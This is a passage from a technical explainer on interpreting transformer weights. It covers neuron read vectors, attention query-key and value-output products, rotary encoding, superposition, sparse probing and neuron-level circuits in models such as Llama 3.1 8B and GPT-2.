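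If this is right, the neuron normally makes "California" less likely when the stream already favours it and the gate is open, and a TARS edit of its row would promote the token the edit was meant to remove. Alternatively, Davies may have fixed only the result of the linear input, before the gate multiplies it, in which case a slightly negative gate would reverse the sign. Computing the cosine between row 313 and its write vector from the published weights would help decide between these explanations.

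Davies also compared the original model with the conversational version and found that 75.4 percent of linear-input rows had the same top token in both. This shows that the further training barely changed the direction of most rows, which is useful for anyone who wants to reuse labels after such training. However, this isn't evidence that the labels are correct, because a wrong label would be just as likely to stay the same.

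The method failed on "Dumbledore", leading instead to a more general neuron for "wizard". With that neuron clamped, the conversational model named wizards as its favourite characters but never Dumbledore. Sherlock Holmes does have a dedicated neuron. Davies suggests that the training data contained more about Holmes than about Harry Potter, and that less common subjects generally have no single dedicated neuron.

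Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same limit with 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. For each phrase, they picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best distinguished texts with the phrase from texts without it, then looked at the passage that activated each one most. The transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself in 75.6 percent of cases, while the neuron almost never did. Yet the neurons separated the two sets of texts almost perfectly, with a mean score of 0.988 out of 1. A neuron can evidently help detect a phrase even when something else activates it most.

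## What attention heads read

Attention heads also read the residual stream through dot products. But a single row of an attention matrix is usually less meaningful than a row of an MLP matrix, because the model uses the results differently.

A head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then copies information from the relevant tokens. It multiplies the current token's normalized stream x_t by a query matrix. It also multiplies the stream x_s of every token up to and including the current one by a key matrix and a value matrix:

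q = W_Q x_t, k = W_K x_s, v = W_V x_s

The attention score of token s is q · k / √d_head, where d_head is the number of entries in a query (128 in Llama 3.1 8B). A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the values v, multiplies the average by its output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the current token's stream.

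Each entry of q is the dot product of x_t with one row of the query matrix, so that row is a read vector like a neuron's. But an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each pre-activation separately, which ties every neuron to a particular direction. A head only multiplies each entry of q by the matching entry of k and adds up the products.

### Rows without fixed meanings

Suppose a head has two query rows and two key rows, and for some pair of tokens the query is (2, 1) and the key is (1, 3), so their dot product is 5. If we replace the first query row with the sum of both query rows and subtract the first key row from the second, the query becomes (3, 1), the key becomes (1, 2), and the dot product is still 5. The head behaves exactly as before, but if the first query row detected French and the second detected plural nouns, the new first row responds to a mixture of the two.

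The same works for any invertible matrix M, if one multiplies all queries by M and all keys by its inverse transpose:

(Mq) · (M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ k = q · k

If each query has 128 entries, M has 16,384 numbers, which we can choose almost freely. Elhage and colleagues conclude that studying individual coordinates of queries, keys or values makes little sense. Training might still give some rows a meaning of their own, because the Adam optimizer treats each coordinate separately, but the architecture doesn't require it.

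What M cannot change is the product of the two matrices, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. In terms of this product, the score is

x_tᵀ W_QK x_s / √d_head

W_QK takes two vectors, one from each token, and returns a number, whereas a neuron's read vector takes only one. In Llama 3.1 8B, W_QK is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of rank at most 128, so it reads at most 128 dimensions of each token's residual stream. Like the query and key matrices, W_V and W_O can change without changing their product, W_OV = W_O W_V, if W_V is multiplied by an invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse. Four query heads in this model share each set of keys and values, so changing a shared key or value matrix while keeping these products the same requires a matching change in all four heads.

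W_QK determines where a head copies from, and W_OV determines what it writes after reading a token there. If we hold the recorded attention weights fixed, the head's output is linear in the streams it reads. The separation also causes errors, which Elhage and colleagues saw frequently. In one of their examples, a head in a small one-layer model attends from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". This makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but the head has to do the same for "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

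### A score as a sum of paired detectors

The singular value decomposition provides read vectors that do not depend on M. It writes the product as

W_QK = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

The strengths σ_i are positive, the vectors u_i have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and so are the vectors v_i. The score then becomes

(1 / √d_head) Σ σ_i (u_i · x_t)(v_i · x_s)

Each term is a strength multiplied by two dot products. The first measures how far the current token's residual stream points along u_i, and the second measures how far the earlier token's residual stream points along v_i. A head has at most d_head such terms.

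Consider a head with a single term that amounts to "look for a name". The vector u detects that a name is likely to come next, and v detects that a token is a name. Let σ = 16 and d_head = 64, so the score is 2 (u · x_t)(v · x_s). Suppose that v · x_s is 1.5 for "Mary", 0.1 for "shop" and −0.2 for "the". The attention weights depend on the current token:

| u · x_t | Scores for "Mary", "shop", "the" | Attention weights |
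|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 0.4, −0.8 | 99.5%, 0.4%, 0.1% |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| −2 | −6, −0.4, 0.8 | 0.1%, 23%, 77% |

A neuron with the read vector v would respond to "Mary" in every context, but here the response also depends on the current token and changes sign when u · x_t does. Two negative dot products give a positive score, so the term also matches contexts that rule out a name with the tokens least like names. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the score unchanged, just as reversing the signs of a gated neuron's linear input vector and write vector leaves its output unchanged.

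Real heads that look for names need more than one term. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", but a single term for names would give both Mary and John high scores. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, summarize earlier work on how the model avoids this. Some heads detect which name is repeated and its position, and others, called name movers, use this information to attend to the other name and copy it. Makelov and colleagues found that the query of one name mover represents the name that occurs once, the repeated name, and the order of the two.

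Singular vectors may not separate such features. The decomposition makes its directions orthogonal even if the features are not. If several strengths are equal, it also does not determine the individual vectors uniquely. For example, a head that matches two features equally strongly might have the score x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, where x and y are the two tokens' streams. Rotating both pairs of coordinates by the same angle gives another valid decomposition, in which each vector mixes the two features. If the strengths are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can cause the same mixing.

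The softmax further complicates interpretation because its output doesn't change when the same number is added to all of a query's scores. If all earlier tokens share an offset m in their streams, the term x_tᵀ W_QK m is the same for each of them and has no effect on the attention weights. A large dot product with v is therefore informative only relative to the other tokens' dot products. Elhage and colleagues also warn that entries of W_QK are not comparable between different queries, and they know of no clearly right way to normalize them.

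### How rotary encoding adds distance

The score described so far does not depend on the tokens' positions. Llama models add position information with rotary position encoding, which groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the usual scheme, the first pair rotates by one radian per token, and each later pair rotates by a smaller angle.

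Write R_t for the rotation at position t. Rotating a query at position t and a key at position s gives

(R_t q) · (R_s k) = qᵀ R_(s−t) k

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens. The head therefore has a different product for every distance:

W_QK(s − t) = W_Qᵀ R_(s−t) W_K

If a query and a key both have (1, 0) in the fastest pair, that pair contributes 1 to their dot product at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and −0.99 at distance 3. With the same values, a pair that turns by a thousandth of a radian per token still contributes 0.54 at distance 1,000. A head that matches a name anywhere in a long text therefore has to use slow pairs, while fast pairs can help it select a nearby position.

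Rotary encoding also removes most of the freedom to change basis. The matrix M must now leave the score unchanged at every distance, so it has to commute with all the rotations. When the pairs turn at different speeds, M can only rotate and rescale each pair. This gives M two free parameters per pair, so a head of size 128 has 128 instead of 16,384. Single rows still have no fixed meaning, but the plane spanned by a pair of query rows in the residual stream does not depend on the choice of M. The Pythia models rotate only a quarter of each head's entries, and M can still mix the unrotated entries freely with one another.

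Multiplying W_Qᵀ by W_K without the rotation gives the correct product only at distance 0. At other distances, the singular vectors can differ. A shared offset in the keys also no longer cancels, because its contribution varies with distance. It raises the attention scores at some distances relative to others, regardless of which tokens are there.

### Scores that are cosines

Without further normalization, the lengths of queries and keys affect attention as much as the angle between them does. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) predicts that changes in these lengths can make a head that attends to one token switch abruptly to another. In models trained to do addition, artificially changing the lengths by up to about 10 percent caused this switch about 1 percent of the time.

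Some models now normalize each query and key as well as the stream. Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 apply RMSNorm to every head's query and key, which gives both vectors length √d_head before the gains. The score is then

(√d_head · √d_head · cos θ) / √d_head = √d_head cos θ

When each head's query and key are normalized to a fixed length, their attention score is a scaled cosine. For a head of size 128, the score lies between −11.3 and 11.3, though gains can widen or narrow this range. OLMo 2 normalizes the queries of all heads in a layer together, so its scores are not exactly scaled cosines.

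Normalizing the query and keys can change which token a head attends to most. Take the query (1, 0) and the keys (3, 4) and (2, 0). The first key has the higher dot product with the query, 3 against 2, but its cosine is only 0.6, while the second key's is 1. With normalization, the head therefore attends more to the second. Normalization also makes the singular terms depend on each other, because anything the key matrix reads lengthens the key, and dividing by that length weakens the contribution of everything else. In the name example, a token that is both a name and something irrelevant to the query could receive less attention than a token that is only a name.

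Normalization restricts M further, because rescaling a single pair would change the cosines. If a model also has rotary encoding and the two gains within each pair differ, M can only reverse the signs of whole pairs or rescale the entire query or key. The head's behaviour then almost completely determines each row, but a row still may not be interpretable, because the score adds up the products from all the rows.

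It is less clear whether this extra normalization improves a model. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* tested a version that also normalizes values, which performed about as well as the ordinary design on inputs like the training data but worse on other inputs.

### What value-output products show about tokens

Researchers have had more success interpreting W_OV, the value-output product, than W_QK, the query-key product. In 2022, researchers projected the singular vectors of GPT-2 Medium's W_OV matrices onto the vocabulary, and many gave lists of related words. One late head had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Random matrices gave no such lists. The same method did not give readable lists for W_QK, possibly because many heads match grammar or position instead of topics.

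Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, test heads for whole relations instead of single directions. They multiply W_OV by the embeddings of all tokens on the input side and the output vectors of all tokens on the other, which gives a table of how strongly the head promotes each output token when it reads each input token. They count a head as mapping countries to capitals if, for at least 15 percent of their country and capital pairs, the capital is among the highest-scoring outputs for the country, such as "Paris" for "France".

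They applied this to 20 relations in six models, then ran the models and checked which tokens the heads promoted. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the score from the weights and the score from the outputs was 0.85 for capitals and 0.90 for antonyms when a head attended only to the word in question. With ordinary attention, it was 0.85 and 0.86. The correlation was much lower for the locations of famous works (0.45) and for a word's last letter (0.36). The table uses a token's embedding in place of the residual stream at the head's layer, but earlier layers may have added a lot to the stream by then.

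Setting the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero reduced accuracy on capitals from 0.97 to 0.00. Removing random heads instead left it at 0.95, and removing the capital heads did not harm performance on other tasks. But removing the heads for comparatives such as "bigger" also reduced accuracy on other tasks, from 0.92 to 0.63. The experiments removed up to 150 heads from the smaller models, so they show that these heads matter as a group.

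In Llama 3.1, heads that share keys and values often implement the same or similar relations. This makes sense because their value-output products read the stream through the same W_V and differ only in W_O. These products don't show when the heads attend to a country, because that depends on W_QK.

Weak singular directions can matter too. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with those expected from random matrices. Some types of matrix stayed close to random, while others departed clearly, among their smallest singular values as well as their largest. Wherever the values departed, the corresponding singular vectors overlapped considerably with the main directions in which activations vary. Discarding weak terms may therefore discard something the model learned. This analysis concerns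 separate weight matrices, though, and changing M can change the singular values of W_Q without changing those of W_QK.

### What query-key products match

The simplest way to interpret W_QK is to insert a token's embedding as x_t and find the tokens that match the result. McCormick did this for the first four layers of BERT in *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*. In one head of the first layer, "drive" matched "disk", "flash" and "wheel"; "watch" matched "wrist"; and "dog" matched "hot", "guard" and "hound". The head appears to match ambiguous words with words that clarify their meaning.

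But in the same head "elephant" matched "fan" and "mac", and "surveillance" matched "shah". Many of the listed cosines are between 0.1 and 0.2. BERT's residual stream has 768 dimensions and its vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so the best match to a meaningless direction would have a cosine of about 0.16 even if the embeddings were spread evenly. The good examples are therefore convincing only if their words fit together well, which is hard to judge when the examples were picked from dozens of lists.

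Features from a sparse autoencoder make it possible to decompose the score for a real pair of tokens. If x_t ≈ Σ f_i d_i and x_s ≈ Σ g_j d_j, where d_i is a feature's decoder column and f_i and g_j are the feature activations at the two tokens, then

x_tᵀ W_QK x_s ≈ Σ f_i g_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j)

The factor in brackets measures how strongly feature i at the current token matches feature j at the earlier one. The SAE's bias and reconstruction error add further terms. If 50 features are active at each token, a pair of tokens gives 2,500 products, not counting those terms. For a dictionary of 32,000 features, the full table of bracketed factors has about a billion entries per head. With rotary encoding, each head has a separate table for each distance between tokens.

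*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tries to reduce such sums to short rules for GPT-2 Small. It notes that attention can depend on the balance of many positive and negative products, which a short rule cannot express. It narrows the search to features of the earlier token that both raise the attention score and promote a given output. This would miss a head that finds a token by the word before it and then copies the token itself.

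Another approach starts by choosing the feature. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) pair each query with a key that matches it in the chosen feature and with one that does not, keeping other features the same. They average the matrix qkᵀ separately over the matching and mismatched pairs, then subtract one average from the other.

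For example, suppose a variable z, equal to 1 or −1, adds za to the query and zb to a matching key. The average of qkᵀ then contains abᵀ for matching keys and −abᵀ for mismatched ones. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels everything unrelated to the match and leaves 2abᵀ. A singular value decomposition of this difference gives the directions of a and b, and W_Qᵀa is the corresponding read vector in the residual stream.

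The method was tested on single attention heads of size 8 or 16, trained to find the right item in a list of 16. Two hidden variables identified the item, and each occupied a known number of dimensions. The method recovered both numbers as long as their sum was smaller than the head size. In a test on 51,200 examples, exchanging two tokens' coordinates in the recovered key subspaces moved all the attention from one token to the other. Exchanging their coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect. When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them into overlapping directions and the method no longer recovered the correct numbers.

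Lee, Belinkov and colleagues then applied the method to the chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. They report interpretable low-dimensional subspaces, for example in heads that attend to list items in a requested category. They can also calculate how much each subspace contributes to a score and how much remains unexplained.

Researchers still choose the feature, and the small heads often split what the researchers had treated as one variable into independent parts. The results also depend on the choice of basis. Changing M turns the difference matrix C into MCM⁻¹, which has the same rank and corresponding subspaces but can have different singular values and vectors, so the subspaces are more trustworthy than the individual directions within them.

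*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) claims that the singular vectors of MLP weights separate into interpretable parts, with no need to train an extra network. There is no comparably general result for query-key products.

### Measuring the connection between two heads

A head reads a stream that includes what earlier heads wrote. In the text "Mr Dursley … Mr", for example, one head copies each token's identity into the stream of the next token, so the stream at "Dursley" records that "Mr" came before it. At the second "Mr", a head in a later layer matches the current token with this record, attends to "Dursley" and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next word. Elhage and colleagues call this later head an induction head. In a two-layer model without MLPs, induction heads continued repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics could not help.

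To find connected heads from the weights alone, they use a composition score. Let A be the W_OV of the earlier head and B the W_QK of the later one. The score for the later head's keys is

‖BA‖ / (‖B‖ ‖A‖)

Here ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm of A, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For queries, B is the transpose of W_QK, and for values, B is the later head's W_OV.

This score is the matrix counterpart of a cosine. If each head has a single singular term, with the earlier head writing along u and the later one reading along r, the strengths cancel and the score is |r · u|, the absolute value of the cosine between the two vectors. With more terms, the squared score is the average of the squared cosines between each direction that B reads and each that A writes, weighted by their squared strengths. *formalizing composition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the score cannot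 exceed 1, because the norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms.

In practice the score stays far below 1. If two heads of size 64 use the same 64 dimensions with equal strength, each direction in one head has a cosine of 1 with one direction in the other and 0 with the remaining 63, so the score is only 1/√64 = 0.125. For random directions in a stream of d dimensions, the typical score is 1/√d, or 0.036 for d = 768, so we need a baseline here, as we do for cosines between vectors. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape.

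The first diagram of the scores contained an error because the code rearranged the product in a way that preserves eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. It showed the induction heads connected to only one earlier head. The corrected diagram still has that connection, but it also shows two of the induction heads reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The score has no sign, so it does not show whether the earlier head increases or reduces later attention. It does not account for which directions real activations use, and with rotary encoding it can change with the distance between tokens. It can also miss a connection through a single feature. Suppose two heads of size 64 share one direction exactly, all their other directions are at right angles, and all strengths are equal. The score is then 1/64, or about 0.016, which is less than half of what two random heads would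 get in a stream of 768 dimensions.

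## Weight vectors that combine several features

A neuron's pre-activation, like the composition score between two heads, is a single number that sums many contributions. Even someone who knew every feature's exact direction could not tell from that number alone which features produced it.

### Intended terms and cross terms

Give each feature i a direction v_i of length 1. Write the residual stream as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's current strength z_j, and write the read vector as another such sum with fixed coefficients c_i:

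x = Σ z_j v_j and w = Σ c_i v_i

If we leave normalization aside, multiplying the two sums gives

w · x = Σ c_i z_i + Σ c_i z_j (v_i · v_j)

where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j. The first sum contains the intended terms, in which each feature contributes according to its own coefficient. The second contains the cross terms, which arise only because the directions overlap. If all directions were orthogonal, the cross terms would be zero.

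For example, let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. If w = v₁ + v₂ = (1.6, 0.8) and x = 2v₁ + v₂ = (2.6, 0.8), the dot product is 4.8. The intended terms contribute 2 + 1 = 3 and the cross terms contribute the other 1.8.

The coefficients can be misleading about what a neuron responds to. The read vector w = v₁ has a coefficient of zero for the second feature, but that feature at strength 5 gives a dot product of 3, the same as the first feature at strength 3. The read vector w = v₁ − 0.6v₂ = (0.64, −0.48) has a coefficient of −0.6 for the second feature but doesn't respond to it at all, because w · v₂ = 0. If there are more features than dimensions, many different sets of coefficients give the same w. The product w · v_j has neither problem, because it includes the cross terms.

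If a neuron's read vector is (1, 1) over two orthogonal features, a pre-activation of 4 could come from the first feature at strength 4, the second at strength 4, or both at strength 2. Normalization does not rule out any of these cases, because the rest of the stream can make up the difference in length. A second neuron with the read vector (1, −1) would get 4, −4 and 0 in the three cases, so the two neurons together can distinguish them.

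### Either feature, or only both

The bias determines what a neuron does with such a sum. Let features A and B each have strength 0 or 1, and let a ReLU neuron read them with w = (1, 1):

| Bias | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first neuron activates when either feature is present, while the second, a conjunction detector, activates only when both are. Their read vectors are identical, so we can't distinguish the two neurons by studying directions alone.

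The conjunction detector works only if the feature strengths stay within limits. If A reaches 2, A alone gives an activation of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, the same as A and B together. A gated neuron that reads A with its gate and B with its linear input is more robust, because its activation is zero whenever B is absent, however strong A is.

### Many features behind one good cosine

If a read vector is the sum of k orthogonal unit feature directions, its length is √k and its dot product with each direction is 1, so its cosine with each is 1/√k. For k = 16, the cosine is 0.25, which is still 16 standard deviations above chance in a 4,096-dimensional stream. A researcher who tested a neuron with this read vector against only one of the features would correctly conclude that the neuron reads that feature, but would miss the other 15.

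The squares of a read vector's cosines with orthogonal feature directions add up to at most 1, so a close match with one feature limits how closely the vector can match others. A cosine of 0.25 accounts for only 6 percent of the vector's squared length. A cosine of 0.5, the cutoff that Gerstner and Schütze used to compare read and write vectors, accounts for 25 percent and leaves room for three more features with the same cosine. Even a cosine of 0.9 leaves room for another feature with a cosine of 0.44.

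At the other extreme, a read vector could combine 150 orthogonal features equally and still have a cosine of 0.08 with each. In a search of all the MLP read vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, a cosine that small would not be distinguishable from a chance match.

The remaining part of a read vector may include other features, but some of it may also be left over from random initialization, and some may cancel interference. A single cosine is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

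### More features than dimensions

One reason for a read vector to respond to several features is lack of room. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with networks so small that they could specify every feature themselves. Each input was a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature was 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list x to a shorter vector h and then tried to reconstruct it:

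h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed vector. The second step uses the transpose of W, so this column is both the write vector and the read vector for feature i. The loss was the squared error, weighted more heavily for some features than for others.

In one experiment, the network had to fit 20 features into 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always stored only the five most important features, at right angles to each other. The version with the ReLU did the same when the features were always active. When they were active less often, it also stored extra features along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. At first these came in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and more complicated arrangements appeared as the features became rarer.

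A network can store two features in one dimension by representing the first as 1 and the second as −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. It reads them out as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, the network reconstructs both perfectly, because the ReLU sets the other feature's negative value to zero. It makes an error only when both are active, which seldom happens if the features are rare.

If the two features are equally important and each is active with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is p²/3. If the network instead uses the whole dimension for the first feature and always outputs the second feature's average, the error is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error for any p below 4/7, and at p = 0.05 the error is about 19 times smaller. Without the ReLU, sharing would be useless because each feature would appear in the other's output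 as an equally large negative number.

In a larger space, features can overlap slightly instead of pointing in exactly opposite directions. Suppose a neuron in a stream of 4,096 dimensions reads a single feature of strength 1, while 100 other features with random directions are also active at strength 1. Each contributes a cross term of typical size 1/64, and together they add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16. A bias of −0.5 removes nearly all of this noise. The noise depends on how many features are active at once, not on the total number, so the model could represent far more than 4,096 features.

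Reading several features at once increases the noise. A read vector that is the sum of 16 such directions is four times as long as each one, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.63. A bias of −0.5 is then too small to suppress the noise. A neuron that combines many features therefore needs a higher threshold, or help from other neurons.

Unlike a language model, the toy model only stores and retrieves features that it receives ready-made, and it has no separate read and write vectors. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but they show that training can produce superposition without anyone designing it in.

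*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this kind of storage, which it calls representational superposition, from computational superposition, in which a layer has to detect more features than it has neurons. Crowded storage in the stream produces cross terms even for a neuron that reads exactly one direction. In computational superposition, a layer with n neurons that detects many more than n features must, on average, use each neuron for more than one, so some read vectors have to include several intended features.

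Establishing superposition requires showing that there are more features than neurons, so finding polysemantic neurons is not enough. The two neurons with read vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both polysemantic, but they detect only two features between them.

### Conjunctions and cancellation

Some read vectors combine features so that the neuron can compute a new one. To detect the phrase "social security", a neuron can read one direction that represents the current token as "security" and another that represents the previous token as "social", which an attention head has copied forward. With a suitable threshold, the neuron activates only when both are present, so it detects a single feature, the phrase, and is not polysemantic even though its read vector matches two words.

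Conversely, what looks to a researcher like a single feature is sometimes a combination of several neurons' features. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. A model may have one neuron for soccer, one for the person's gender and one for whether the person is alive. A classifier that needs all three would look like evidence that the model spreads one feature across polysemantic neurons, although each neuron has a clear meaning.

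A third reason is cancellation, as when a filter cancels a distractor. The vector v₁ − 0.6v₂ above is an example. The second feature makes no difference to the neuron's pre-activation, but someone who decomposed the vector into feature directions would find two features with opposite signs, and might conclude that the neuron detects the first in the absence of the second.

Testing each feature separately can often distinguish the three cases. A neuron that combines features because the layer has too few neurons to represent them separately will respond to each feature alone. A conjunction detector responds only when its features occur together, and a neuron that cancels a feature does not respond to that feature. The test requires knowing the neuron's bias and realistic feature strengths as well as its read vector.

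### The "social security" neurons

In 2023, the best evidence that real language models use superposition came from sparse probing. A sparse probe predicts a property from the activations of at most k neurons in an MLP layer, whereas an ordinary probe can use all of them. With k = 1, the method finds the neuron that best predicts the property. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and plain GELU neurons.

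One set of features consisted of 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For each, the researchers looked for neurons that activated on the whole phrase but not when either word appeared with a different partner. Many neurons distinguished these cases almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, each of these neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model activated on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

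The strongest activations did not show this variety. When the researchers searched 10 billion tokens of training text for the 20 inputs that activated the "prime factors" neuron most, 16 were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A label based on those examples would have missed nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

A neuron that responds to hundreds of phrases can still be useful to the model in combination with other neurons. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer that all activate on "social security". Each also activates on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations was almost always higher for "social security" than for any other combination of tokens they observed. If each neuron responded to a random 1 percent of other phrases, only about one in a million of those phrases would activate all three. A later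 layer can read this sum from the residual stream if the three neurons' write vectors share a direction.

Phrases suit this arrangement because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish alternating interference, where one feature is present and the model must not mistake it for another, from simultaneous interference, where two features are present at once. A threshold handles alternating interference well. Simultaneous interference is harder to handle because the neuron has to distinguish one feature at double strength from two features at normal strength, but it cannot occur with two-word phrases.

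Suppose 20 features are placed at equal angles around a circle, so that neighbours are 18 degrees apart, and a ReLU neuron should return 1 for its own feature and 0 for either neighbour. Its read vector must then have a length of 1/(1 − cos 18°) = 20.4, and its bias must be −19.4. This works when only one feature is present at a time. If the two neighbours appear together, the neuron returns 19.4, far more than for its own feature. With only five features on the circle, a length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45 are enough.

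Crowding therefore shows up in the weights as long read vectors with large negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's read vector by the neuron's bias and found, as they expected, that the product was much more negative in the early layers than in the rest. They infer that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than later ones. This evidence is indirect, because a conjunction detector with a single meaning also needs a negative bias.

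Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to respond to a single feature. One was active almost only in French text, and another responded to the word "return" only in code written in Go. Setting the French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8 percent and left other languages nearly unchanged. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing a similar neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. The researchers caution that they cannot prove such a neuron responds to only one feature, because a second feature might be too rare to appear in any sample.

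### Recovering random directions

Finding a feature in a layer's activations is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a linear regression can also partly recover directions that have no particular meaning. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) chose random directions in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. For each direction, they trained a linear regression to predict the stream's dot product with it from the next MLP layer's post-GELU activations. On new text, the regressions explained 71 percent of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

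In a second test, they either added a random direction to the stream or subtracted it, and trained a classifier to tell from the neurons which they had done. The classifier was right 99.6 percent of the time when the change was a tenth of the stream's length, and 83 percent of the time when it was a thousandth.

Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 read vectors in a stream of 768 dimensions, and they span the whole space. Any direction r is therefore a weighted sum of read vectors, r = Σ c_i w_i, so for a stream vector x, r · x = Σ c_i (w_i · x). The pre-activations thus contain everything that was linearly readable in the stream, and the GELU evidently destroys only part of it.

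A probe that uses all of a layer's neurons can recover features that no neuron was trained to detect. Sparse probing partly avoids this problem by limiting how many neurons the probe uses. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the 50 best single neurons for each compound word with the 50 best directions after multiplying the activations by a random matrix. The neurons predicted the compound words better, which suggests that training aligns features with neurons to some degree, even when the neurons are polysemantic.

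### Small circuits of single neurons

Results like these persuaded many researchers that single neurons were the wrong unit for explaining a model, and that they should first decompose activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a similar method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) challenges this view. The paper looks for circuits, small sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task, and compares neurons with SAE features as the components.

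The main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two scores, using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They kept the top k neurons and replaced every other neuron's activation by its average over the dataset. If D stands for the resulting difference in scores, a circuit's faithfulness is

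(D with only the circuit active − D with all neurons averaged) / (D of the full model − D with all neurons averaged)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. In the opposite test, only the circuit's neurons were averaged, which should remove the preference for the correct verb.

About 100 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough to control its choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests, using 40 new pairs per type of sentence. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller for the same accuracy. The researchers attribute the poor results of neurons in earlier comparisons to which neurons were used and how each neuron's contribution was estimated. Earlier work had taken the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons, but these are coordinates of the residual stream and need not mean anything individually. Using the activations before the output matrix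 made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimation method closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

In a second task, the chat-tuned version of the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". In most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

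These results contradict the claim that neurons mix too many features to give small, accurate circuits, at least for the tasks tested. They conflict much less with the evidence for polysemantic neurons, because a neuron can have one clear role in a task while responding to many other things elsewhere. For example, a read vector might be the sum of a direction for plural subjects and a direction for ice hockey. On sentences about parents and athletes' managers, the hockey term hardly changes, so it acts like part of the bias, and the neuron works as a plural detector within that dataset. The averaging reinforces this, because replacing a neuron's activation with its mean does little harm if the activation is nearly constant.

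The neuron descriptions in the Dallas circuit also support this view. One neuron in the group for Dallas responds primarily to Houston, according to its automatic description. A neuron in the group that promotes "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'". These descriptions may be wrong or incomplete, but if they are roughly right, the neurons help with the answer without representing Dallas or Austin in general. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons look distinct at their strongest activations but less so over their whole range, which is also consistent with this.

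The three "social security" neurons were a small set, and Gurnee and colleagues described early layers as using sparse combinations of polysemantic neurons. If so, circuits for a narrow task should be small. Their results do not support the assumption that an SAE must give even smaller circuits, and the comparison by Arora and colleagues is direct evidence against that assumption.

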